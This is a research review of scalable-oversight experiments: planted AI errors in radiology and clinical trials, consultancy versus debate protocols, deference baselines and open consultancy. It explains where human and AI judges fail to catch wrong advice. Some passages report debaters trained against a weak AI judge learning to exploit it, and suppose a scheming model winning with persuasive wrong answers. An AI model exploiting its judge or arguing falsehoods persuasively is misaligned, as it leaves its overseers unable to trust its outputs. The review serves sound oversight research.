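Two earlier experiments did include decisions without AI. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions. The first session had no AI. In the others, each X-ray came with a supposed AI result of "normal" or "abnormal", which a researcher had chosen. The results were wrong for the same 12 X-rays each time. Depending on the session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would be kept in the patient's file or deleted. In one session, a box also marked the suspicious area on X-rays labelled "abnormal".

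| Type of planted error | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer labelled "normal" (4 X-rays): cancers missed | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| No cancer labelled "abnormal" (8 X-rays): unnecessary follow-up scans recommended | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The comparison is with the same radiologists reading the same X-rays alone, so the increases represent harm and can't come from losing good advice. The first row stands out because radiologists almost never missed these four cancers on their own. The estimates are imprecise, though. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story, leaving 20 readings per session for the cancers labelled "normal".

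The evidence that the box helped is weaker. No box appeared on the X-rays with missed cancers, since the AI had labelled them "normal". The researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays left radiologists more attention for these ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so the radiologists may also have become more familiar with the X-rays or warier of AI.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, in which 457 hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. Clinicians first assessed two cases without AI, then three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI, 2.9 percentage points higher with the standard model and 11.3 points lower with the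 biased one.

The gap between the two models was therefore 14.2 points, and about four-fifths of it was harm compared with working alone. An experiment without the first two cases would have found the same gap but couldn't have shown how much of it was harm. The four-fifths figure isn't exact, because the cases without AI always came first, according to the medical magazine The Hospitalist, and practice or tiredness could have affected the later answers.

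Some clinicians saw image explanations showing which parts of a chest X-ray the model had used. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased model's explanations focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and the researchers expected clinicians to notice. The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy from the unaided level by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, and the difference wasn't significant.

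*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, also found that people who saw wrong AI suggestions chose wrong answers significantly more often than a control group that saw no suggestions. Expertise gave limited protection. When the AI gave only its answer and that answer was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 75.5%.

### A high error rate can exaggerate detection

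The advice was wrong for 13% of the chest X-rays and for half of the cases for the Lahore physicians who received planted errors. Both rates are far above the 2.3% in the lung pathology trial. Frequent errors give researchers more data but may make people more alert.

Research on cancer screening suggests how large this effect might be. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms radiologists saw in that period showed cancer. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the hospital's radiologists had missed 30% of the same cancers in the clinic. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers.

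*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares the original screening decisions on 758 mammograms, half with cancer, with the decisions of radiologists who later read the same mammograms in a study. The table shows d′ and c calculated from the published rates. Here the signal is a cancer rather than an AI error, so a high c means radiologists needed strong evidence to flag a mammogram.

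| Study and setting | Cancers flagged | Healthy cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, clinic | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory | 88% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.28 |
| *Reader bias*, original screening | 64% | 4% | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| *Reader bias*, reader study without AI | 84% | 33% | 1.4 | −0.28 |

In both studies, radiologists had a clearly higher c in ordinary screening, but sensitivity (d′) rose in one study and fell in the other. This suggests that the rarity of cancer mainly affects how readily radiologists raise an alarm. Other differences between clinics and laboratories may contribute, particularly that radiologists in the laboratory knew their answers could not lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Evans and colleagues think lower motivation is an unlikely explanation, since people should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

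The same shift could make overseers miss many more AI errors. Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0 in an experiment where half of the advice is wrong. They catch 77% of the errors. If c rises by 0.44 in ordinary use, as it did between Evans and colleagues' two settings, they catch 62%. If it rises by 0.95, as in the other study, they catch 42%. In both cases they are still as good at telling right advice from wrong as they were in the experiment.

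*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, although they still detected fewer than when they did the task manually. One possible explanation is that people check less when they expect fewer errors. An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) didn't test this in people, but it found a similar pattern in an AI reviewer that could look up individual lines of a financial statement to check a draft. The reviewer checked more when the experimenters told it that errors were more common. It caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine.

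One solution is to follow Evans and colleagues' procedure by adding a few cases with planted AI errors to a professional's normal work. The cases should come from past patients under fictitious names, so that a missed error harms nobody. In their mammography study, radiologists learned from the software that a case was a test when they tried to file an abnormal report. The main difficulty is recruiting enough participants, since each person sees so few errors. In the clinic, radiologists averaged about eight of the 100 test mammograms each.

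### Choosing which errors to plant

Detection also depends on the size of the error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had changed. The experts disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings, compared with 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. These rates give d′ values of about 0.7, 1.1 and 1.4, so the researchers could have doubled the experts' measured sensitivity by planting four-point errors instead of two-point ones. Experts who recognised a bad rating often left their own ratings unchanged, so an experiment that counts only changed decisions would miss some of the errors they detected.

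Researchers also have to decide whether to add false statements or leave out true ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of both the factual errors and the omissions. AI judges were worse at noticing omissions than factual errors. A test containing only false statements might therefore measure human reviewers fairly well but overstate how well AI overseers perform.

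People can learn to recognise a systematic error, such as a model overdiagnosing one disease in older patients, if they see enough cases and find out the right answers. Random errors don't form a pattern, so people have to examine each answer. Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians three biased predictions without feedback, which gave them little chance to learn the pattern. The results therefore show how clinicians respond to a biased model at first, and clinicians who work with the same model for months might respond differently.

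### Warnings and learning during the experiment

Telling people that an AI makes mistakes may help them check its advice, or it may only make them more willing to reject it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced how much people adopted a biased AI's errors in their own judgments. Afterwards, 93% of warned participants and 81.6% of unwarned participants said they had noticed errors. But noticing that an AI makes errors is easier than recognising each one, and these answers don't show whether the warned group also rejected correct advice more often.

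The Lahore physicians' training probably acted as a general warning. Some experiments instead deliberately build trust first. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The run of correct suggestions may have made the readers more trusting, but anyone using a reliable AI will also see long runs of correct answers.

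Someone who catches a planted error may check everything after it, so their responses to later errors partly reflect suspicion that the experiment created. Presenting cases in random order, as the Lahore trial did, prevents this from affecting some cases more than others, but doesn't remove it. Experimenters could separately analyse each person's response to their first planted error, which would be closer to the situation of an overseer who rarely sees one.

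*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found in an experiment that people missed fewer cancers overall, without raising more false alarms, if they searched the image before seeing the computer's cues. An experiment that asks for a first answer before showing flawed advice may therefore find less harm than one that shows the advice immediately.

### Are planted errors realistic?

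The main objection to this method is that models don't make the mistakes experimenters invent. A planted error may be too easy to catch, for example if the experimenter changes a diagnosis but leaves the reasoning for the original one. It may also be too hard to catch if an expert designed it to deceive other experts.

In the lung pathology trial, pathologists working alone were wrong in at least 81 of the 120 diagnoses where the AI was also wrong (68%), compared with 17% of diagnoses overall. If experimenters plant errors in randomly chosen cases, most of the errors will be in cases that people could have diagnosed themselves, so overseers will probably catch more errors than they would in practice.

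An absurd planted error could also make participants distrust correct advice for the rest of the session. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated an AI 95 on average when it made no mistakes, 66 when it failed to detect people in plausible ways and 54 when its failures were implausible.

Researchers can make planted errors more realistic by copying common mistakes, but only to a degree. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* used 127 planted errors based on common types, and acknowledges that they couldn't capture the variety and context of real ones. The researchers also examined 800 consecutive real reports and found 117 errors, most commonly omissions. Experimenters can use a survey like this to decide which kinds of error to plant and in what proportions.

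It is better to collect errors that the model really made. This is feasible even for a very accurate model, because computer time is cheaper than experts' time. A model that is right 97.7% of the time would make about 230 errors on 10,000 cases with known answers, and participants would need to see only those errors and a selection of correct answers.

The cases a model gets wrong tend to be harder than those it gets right. With language models, researchers can reduce this problem by asking each question many times, keeping the questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and randomly choosing which of its real answers each participant sees. This leaves out questions the model always gets wrong, where its errors may be especially convincing. For those, researchers would have to write a correct answer themselves or ask a model to argue for it, much as consultancy experiments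 ask a model to argue for a wrong one.

Experts can also rate how plausible the planted errors are. The ratings are most informative if the experts see real and planted errors mixed together and try to tell them apart. Even if they can't, the planted errors may be of a kind the model never makes, or may leave out its most common mistakes.

The most direct check is to include some real errors in the experiment and compare how often people catch each kind. If they catch 70% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones of similar importance, the 70% isn't a good estimate of how well they would do in practice. Planted errors could still help researchers compare two ways of overseeing an AI, provided neither works mainly on planted errors. For example, a tool that highlights contradictions might catch many clumsily edited diagnoses but miss a real error that the model has justified consistently.

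## Advisors told which side to argue: consultancy in debate experiments

Planted errors usually come with little supporting argument. In consultancy, a coin flip assigns the advisor an answer, and the advisor must argue for it even if it is wrong. The judge knows that the answer may be wrong.

Because of the coin flip, the advisor's choice of side carries no information. If the advisor is right half of the time, then:

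accuracy = ½ × (share of right advice accepted) + ½ × (share of wrong advice rejected)

A judge who always accepts or always rejects the advisor's answer scores 50%. A judge who accepts a random 70% of answers also scores 50%, since ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.5. The deference baseline is therefore 50% however capable the advisor is.

A judge can still score above 50% because of prior knowledge, so researchers also need to know how the judge would have answered without advice. The score will fall below 50% if the judge finds false arguments more convincing than true ones.

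### One session and the matching debate

Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. In a consultancy session, only the consultant can read the story:

1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and states how likely each one is.
2. The consultant writes up to 1,500 characters in favour of the assigned answer. Up to 500 of these can be quotations from the story, which the software highlights so that the judge knows they are genuine.
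3. The judge replies with questions or comments and updates the probabilities.
4. The judge either stops, which makes the current probabilities final, or pays a small penalty for another round.

In the matching debate, two advisors defend opposite answers. They write their opening statements without seeing each other's, then take turns. Each gets half the consultant's space, so the judge can receive the same total amount of argument and of quotation per round in both protocols.

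The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. A judge who continues for two rounds and finishes with 80% on one answer scores about −0.42 if that answer is right and −2.42 if it is wrong, so the scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

### The first results

In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions with 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The participants served as both judges and advisors, though GPT-4 was the advisor in some sessions. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer. The 88% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row.

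| Advisors | Consultant arguing for the right answer | Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | All consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 60% | 74% (96 sessions) | 84% (154 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 80% (76 sessions) | 78% (87 sessions) |

With human advisors, debate scored 10 points higher than consultancy (p = 0.04). Deference can't explain either score. Prior knowledge can't explain much, because judges began within five points of 50% in 91% of debates. Judges also saw less of the story in debates (3.5% on average) than in consultancies with humans (5.8%), so seeing more of it doesn't explain debate's higher score.

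A more likely explanation is that an opponent brings up the evidence a dishonest advisor leaves out. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the wrong decisions in human consultancies to judges failing to get key evidence from the consultant, but that is only about 13 sessions. Debates also began in February and consultancies in June, and the group of participants changed, so differences in the participants or their experience could have affected the gap.

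The judges' accuracy makes their performance look somewhat better than their scores do. Their average score beat the −1 they could get by saying 50% and stopping only in human debates, where it was −0.89. The other three averages were between −1.16 and −1.24, partly because judges lost points for extra rounds and partly because they were too confident when wrong.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, added a condition in which people answered without advice. They used stories from the same collection, with GPT-4-Turbo as the advisor. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. In the final phase, 21 people made 953 decisions. The researchers had selected them from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their answers well.

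| Judge | No advice | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People chose the right answer 60% of the time from the question and answers alone, so some wrong answers must have looked implausible. A consultant who argued for the wrong answer half of the time still raised their accuracy by 18 points, probably because the sessions included quotations from the story. When Khan and colleagues tested variations with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, it was most accurate when advisors could only quote the story, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The arguments seem to have helped the advisors who were wrong. The quote-only condition is the reverse of a sham, because it removes the persuasion and keeps the evidence. These tests don't show whether people would respond in the same way.

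### Why more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the consultants were, for example by choosing the best of 4 or 16 arguments instead of using the first one. The AI judge's accuracy fell as consultants won more often, but rose as debaters became more persuasive. Recchia and colleagues, who think consultancy can induce automation bias, describe the consultancy pattern as one in which judges agree more with stronger consultants.

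Part of the fall is arithmetic. A consultant who always wins also wins when arguing for the wrong answer, so the judge's accuracy has to be 50%. If the consultant wins a share *w* of sessions, and *w* is at least one half, accuracy can't exceed 1.5 − *w*. For example, if the consultant wins 80% of the time, the judge can be right at most 70% of the time. When Khan and colleagues fitted their trend line, they added an artificial data point of 50% accuracy at a 100% win rate.

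In Khan and colleagues' data, extra persuasion helped the side defending the wrong answer more, a result that arithmetic alone didn't guarantee. They suggest that training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, which left more room to improve on the wrong ones.

Accuracy can fall because a judge accepts more advice or because the judge is worse at telling right advice from wrong. In an invented example where half the advice is right, a judge accepts 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, for an accuracy of 70%. With a more persuasive consultant, the same judge accepts 95% and 75%, and accuracy falls to 60%. Sensitivity (d′) drops from 1.28 to 0.97, while the criterion (c), scored here so that higher values mean more willingness to accept, rises from 0.64 to 1.16. If only c had changed, accuracy would still have fallen to about 63%,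 so most of the loss comes from the judge's greater willingness to accept and the rest from reduced sensitivity.

In a debate, the two advisors argue for competing answers, so persuasion can't push the judge toward accepting both. This may be debate's most useful property. But debate still works only if being persuasive helps the advisor with the right answer more, which was true for these stories but may not be true for other questions.

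### What happens when the judge can see everything

In the story experiments, the advisors had information that the judge lacked. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions from each. On most tasks, the judge had the same information as the advisors and was at a disadvantage only because it was a weaker model. All the judges were AI models.

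Debate beat consultancy on every task. But on tasks where the judge could see everything, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone, and the results varied by judge. On the reading tasks, debate beat letting the judge answer alone without the text, but it did not beat letting the judge answer alone with the text.

Debate can therefore beat consultancy without helping the judge. If a judge scores 70% alone, 62% with a consultant and 70% with two debaters, debate's eight-point lead comes entirely from the consultant lowering the judge's score. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Assigning sides is useful for detecting deference, but it makes the advisor much less reliable than most real ones. Open consultancy, in which the advisor chooses its own side,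 is a more realistic comparison for debate.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Unlike judges of unfamiliar stories, these people already had views on the subject. The researchers screened 650 candidates and selected 34 with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. These 68 people completed 448 consultancies and 448 debates with GPT-4o, recording an answer before and after each one.

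Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The final gap of 10.1 points combines a 6.9-point gain with debate, a 1.4-point loss with consultancy and a 1.8-point lead that the debate sessions had at the start.

Rahman and colleagues also report the consultancy results by whether the judge and the consultant were right:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's side | Sessions | Final answer right |
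|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Before the sessions, judges agreed with 62% of the consultants who were right and 39% of those who were wrong. Afterwards they agreed with 84% and 63%. By these figures, the consultants made judges much more willing to accept what they were told (c rose from 0.01 to 0.66) but hardly any better at judging it (d′ rose from 0.58 to 0.67).

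The judges had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. When they disagreed with the consultant, they adopted the consultant's answer 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. But the judges had started out right more often than wrong, so wrong consultants had more right answers to overturn than right consultants had wrong answers to correct. Judges gave up about 71 right answers after hearing wrong consultants and corrected about 62 wrong answers after hearing right ones. If the consultant had been right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would have made judges about 79% accurate. That would look like an impressive improvement on 61%, although always accepting the consultant's answer would have scored 90%.

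Because advisors were assigned sides and judges' first answers were recorded, neither deference nor prior knowledge can explain the gain from debate. Answering a second time might explain some of it, since no group answered twice without advice. Each person also completed several sessions, so the sessions aren't independent and the results are less certain than they would be with 448 separate judges. Among sceptics, debate's final advantage over consultancy was only 4.7 points and wasn't significant (p = 0.2).

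### The October 2026 experiments

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives each person only one question, which avoids the problem of repeated sessions. The questions are about ten developments in science and technology that many people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Participants chose between two statements, took part in a consultancy or read a debate written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. The paper analyses 507 human decisions, but its main comparison uses only 172 of them.

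The table's counts of people who changed their answers come from the published percentages. The p-values are adjusted upward for the number of tests, using Holm's method.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 18 | 16 | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 | 0.028 |
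| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 | 21 | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 | 18 | 1.0 |

The headline result is the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Some of that gain may be regression to the mean, because this group started well below the 50% that guessing would give. The last two groups help to check this, because they also read a debate and answered alone before their discussions began. Across all three debate groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so about 10 points is a better estimate of the gain than 16. In these groups, 58 people corrected a wrong answer and 25 abandoned a right one. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely by chance, so the evidence for a gain is stronger than the separate p-values suggest.

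In consultancy, 34 of the 80 people (43%) changed their minds, compared with 23 of the 92 (25%) in the main debate group. Those who switched in consultancy moved toward the truth about as often as away from it, as they would if they had deferred to a coin flip. Average confidence in consultancy still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in the main debate group.

A significant gain in one group and none in another doesn't show that debate works better than consultancy, because it isn't a direct comparison. The three debate groups together finished about 10 points above the consultancy group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 22, but the consultancy group is too small to show which works better. The groups also differed in procedure and pay. People in consultancies asked questions while the debate groups read finished transcripts, and average pay was £11.48 an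 hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate group.

The subgroups are even smaller. Among the 45 people in the main debate group who began with a false belief about the general topic, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, but the corrected p-value is 0.163. As in Rahman and colleagues' study, nobody answered twice without advice. The existing controls rule out simple deference in the debate groups, since both answers had an advocate, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the arguments and how much from thinking again.

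The AI judges' results were mixed. When the researchers gave them no particular beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate (p = 0.068) and from 84.4% to 76.6% with consultancy (p = 0.041).

The researchers also instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among the copies with true beliefs and rose from 11% to 21% among those with false ones. A consultant assigned a side at random is right half the time, so deferring to it pulls a judge's accuracy toward 50%. These shifts are not visible in the average across the two groups, which only fell from 51.5% to 48%. With debate, both groups moved slightly further toward the belief they had been given.

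### Debate as a source of reward labels

Developers may want to use debate to train models as well as to help people make decisions. A judge would label each of a model's answers as right or wrong, and training would reward the answers labelled right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested the quality of such labels in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. No model was assigned a side, so the researchers compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone.

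When no coin flip decides which side the advisor argues, a judge can look accurate by accepting every solution. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges by macro-F1, which is the average of separate F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. If 70% of the solutions are right, accepting them all gives an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 0.41.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. In those three pairs, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, while their rejections of right ones stayed roughly the same. This suggests that judges got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, since judges who had only become more suspicious would also have rejected more right solutions.

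It is less clear whether the judges themselves got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the successful pairs, the critic was better at this than the judge, so a judge who simply copied the critic would also have improved. Elasky and colleagues argue from the transcripts that successful judges checked the critic's claims, and that in the other two pairs checking became much less common once a critic joined. A control could test this directly by having the critic argue for a randomly assigned verdict. Judges who check the critic's claims should then do only slightly worse, while those who defer to it should do much worse.

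Rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, which may therefore come from having a second opinion rather than from the exchange of arguments.

### A model told to lie may lie badly

Consultancy measures how well judges resist a false argument only if the advisor argues it well. Commercial language models are trained extensively to be helpful and honest, which conflicts with an instruction to defend a falsehood. The clearest example is Michael and colleagues' experiment, where judges were right more often when GPT-4 consultants argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when they argued for the right one (74%). With human consultants, judges were right more often when the consultant argued for the right answer.

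| Consultant | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40% deceived, so 60% | about 12% | 1.4 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 26% | 1.8 | −0.24 |

Judges were more suspicious of GPT-4 in general, and also seemed better at telling when it was wrong. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell because the model lied clumsily or accidentally argued for the other side. Judges who rely on such signs are detecting reluctance or incompetence. They may have no protection against a model that is sincerely mistaken, because it has no instruction to resist and will argue for its wrong answer as well as it argues for any other.

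Khan and colleagues also found that their models often conceded when defending the wrong answer. To reduce this, they revised the instructions and used the most plausible wrong answer to each question. Advisors in the October 2026 experiments were not allowed to concede, but those on the false side also had to keep to a false general belief. In one debate, the advisor had to maintain that nobody had developed reliable supersonic aircraft, against an opponent who could mention Concorde. A lie that large may be unusually easy to refute, although judges in the consultancies, where there was no opponent, did no better than chance.

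Models that lie badly make consultancy look safer than it is, and they probably inflate debate accuracy too, because a bad liar also loses debates. The existing results don't show which protocol benefits more, so debate's real advantage could be larger or smaller than measured. The evidence from persuasive consultants and debaters favours debate, but it comes mainly from selecting the best of several arguments written by models that had learned to be honest. Training a model to win could produce tactics that none of those arguments contained. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* cites a 2026 update in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

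The problem also affects theoretical guarantees, such as those in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which depend partly on how often a person's check lets a false claim through. Each application has to supply this rate, and an estimate from consultants who lie badly would be too low.

Researchers can at least find out how serious the problem is. They can report accuracy separately for each side, because the average would hide a warning sign like GPT-4's result. They can also collect wrong answers that a model reached by itself, then have one copy of the model defend the answer it reached and another defend the same answer on instruction. If judges catch the instructed copy much more often, the experiment is partly measuring how badly the model pretends. Human experts with a reason to win provide another comparison, though they are expensive and may soon be less persuasive than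 the models. In the most demanding test, researchers would train consultants against the judges until the consultants' win rate stopped rising, then measure how much wrong advice the judges still rejected.

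## Whether an oversight method must beat simple deference

When an experiment assigns the advisor's side by coin flip, a person who always defers to the advisor will score about 50%. Real advisors don't choose their answers at random, so deferring to them can score much higher. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person can score 90% by always agreeing with it, without reading its arguments. Researchers disagree about whether an oversight method must beat this deference score to count as working.

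### Trusting the model completely

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the advisor argues for whichever answer it chooses and the judge believes it with complete certainty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of grade-school maths problems, so a judge using OpenTrust would have been just as accurate. The three researchers expect OpenTrust to beat any protocol that pairs a weak judge with a strong advisor, even though its judge provides no oversight, and they conclude that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure.

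Some algebra shows how hard OpenTrust is to beat on two-answer questions. Suppose the advisor is right with probability q, and the overseer rejects a share h of wrong advice and a share f of right advice. Then:

accuracy = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)h

This is higher than q, the deference baseline, only if:

h / f > q / (1 − q)

To beat simple deference to an advisor that is right half the time, an overseer only has to reject wrong advice more often than right advice. If the advisor is right 90% of the time, the overseer has to reject wrong advice more than nine times as often as right advice, and at 99%, more than 99 times as often. An overseer who rejects 70% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice has a d′ of about 1.8, far better than most of the people in the experiments described so far. With the 90% advisor, they would score only 88%, less than the 90% they would get by always deferring.

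Accuracy counts a missed error and a needless rejection as equally bad. If a missed error is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a needless rejection, this overseer is better than deference despite its lower accuracy. A method can therefore be less accurate than OpenTrust and still be worth using.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments on human-AI teams published from 2020 to 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, the teams did significantly worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, although the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Working together tended to reduce performance in making decisions and improve it in creating content. When the AI was better than the person, the team usually did worse than the AI alone, but when the person was better, the team did better than either alone.

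Requiring an oversight method to beat the better of the human alone and the AI alone is a demanding standard, because someone has to know in advance which is better. In an experiment, researchers can use the answer key to find out. A hospital with a new diagnostic model may not know whether the model outperforms its doctors, and may be relying on those doctors to find out.

The October 2026 debate experiments would fail the deference test badly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the most accurate procedure for people, a confidence-weighted vote taken after everyone had read a debate, was right 65% of the time. Before reading any debate, GPT-4o was right on 86% of questions from the same set, and Gemini 3 Flash on 93%. People who only wanted the right answers would have done better to ask either model. But this comparison doesn't show whether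 debate helps people who have no advisor they can safely trust, the situation the experiment was meant to represent.

### What the coin flip is good for

Most debate experiments avoid the OpenTrust problem by assigning the consultant a side at random. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that this makes consultancy too easy to beat, because the judge hears the case for the right answer only half the time, whereas in a debate the judge always hears it. Debate's advantage might show only that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear one side chosen at random. Sudhir and colleagues think this is worth knowing but doesn't help find the best of many possible protocols.

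A judge with no advisor isn't an ideal comparison either. In the experiments where the story is hidden from the judge, a judge with no advisor also doesn't see the quotations that advisors provide, so debate could do better just by showing the judge more of the text.

Defenders of the coin flip reply that they use it because differences between methods are easier to see when the advisor's choice of side carries no information. They never meant it as a realistic way to use an AI. The invented figures below illustrate how much easier the differences are to see with a coin flip.

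| How the judge responds | Accuracy if the advisor is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if the advisor is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Method A: accepts 90% of right advice, rejects 40% of wrong advice | 65% | 85% |
| Method B: accepts 90% of right advice, rejects 70% of wrong advice | 80% | 88% |
| Deference: accepts everything | 50% | 90% |

Method B catches many more errors than method A. With the coin flip, the gap is 15 points, and an experiment would need about 135 independent decisions per method to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With the 90% advisor, the gap is three points, and the experiment would need about 2,000 decisions per method. Recchia and colleagues make the related point that an even split between right and wrong advice lets researchers study both with equal statistical power.

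This is a good reason to use a coin flip when measuring error detection, but it doesn't answer the objection about what debate has to beat. Even if an experiment clearly showed that judges do better with debate than with an assigned consultant, they might do just as well with a single advisor that chose its own side.

### Letting the advisor choose its side

Roger (2024) proposed open consultancy as that tougher comparison. In his version, the model picks an answer and justifies it, a judge rates how likely the answer is to be right, and training rewards the model for a high rating. Kenton and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues use the name more loosely, for any protocol in which the advisor picks its side, with or without training.

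The training is central to Roger's argument. He assumes that a true answer is usually easier to argue for than a false one. If so, a model trained only to convince the judge will learn to choose true answers. Suppose a judge gives a true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the best case for it, and a false answer 0.6 after hearing the best case for that. If the judge accepts anything above 0.5, they would accept both answers and score 50% with an assigned consultant. An open consultant that has learned what convinces the judge would always choose the true answer, so the judge would score 100%.

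Roger would then use the trained model's choice as the final answer. This resembles OpenTrust, but the judge contributes earlier, by rating arguments during training. The method fails if the argument for the wrong answer is more convincing. A scheming model could then win with the wrong answer every time, while a consultant assigned an answer would argue for the right one half the time.

Khan, in *All of Akbir Khan's Comments + Replies*, disputes the assumption that an argument is equally convincing under every protocol and to every judge. In consultancy, a judge who isn't an expert might see a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and, on another occasion, an equally plausible proof that it is irrational, and give both claims a high probability. In a debate, the two probabilities have to add up to one, and each side can attack the other's proof. The true answer might therefore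 have an advantage in debate that it lacks in consultancy, in which case training an open consultant would not make it honest.

Roger agrees that debate will probably work better with very capable AIs, because debaters often need to respond to each other's arguments. He and Khan differ mainly on how soon that matters and for which tasks. Experiments could settle this only if researchers trained the consultants, which they did not do in the open consultancy experiments described here.

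Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy using their existing consultancy transcripts rather than new sessions. They kept the transcripts in which the assigned side matched the answer the consultant gave when asked directly. The consultant was right on 88% of questions with a text hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions where the judge saw everything, and 71% of questions with images. For open debate, they selected debates in the same way, treating the debater whose side matched the model's own answer as the one that had chosen its side.

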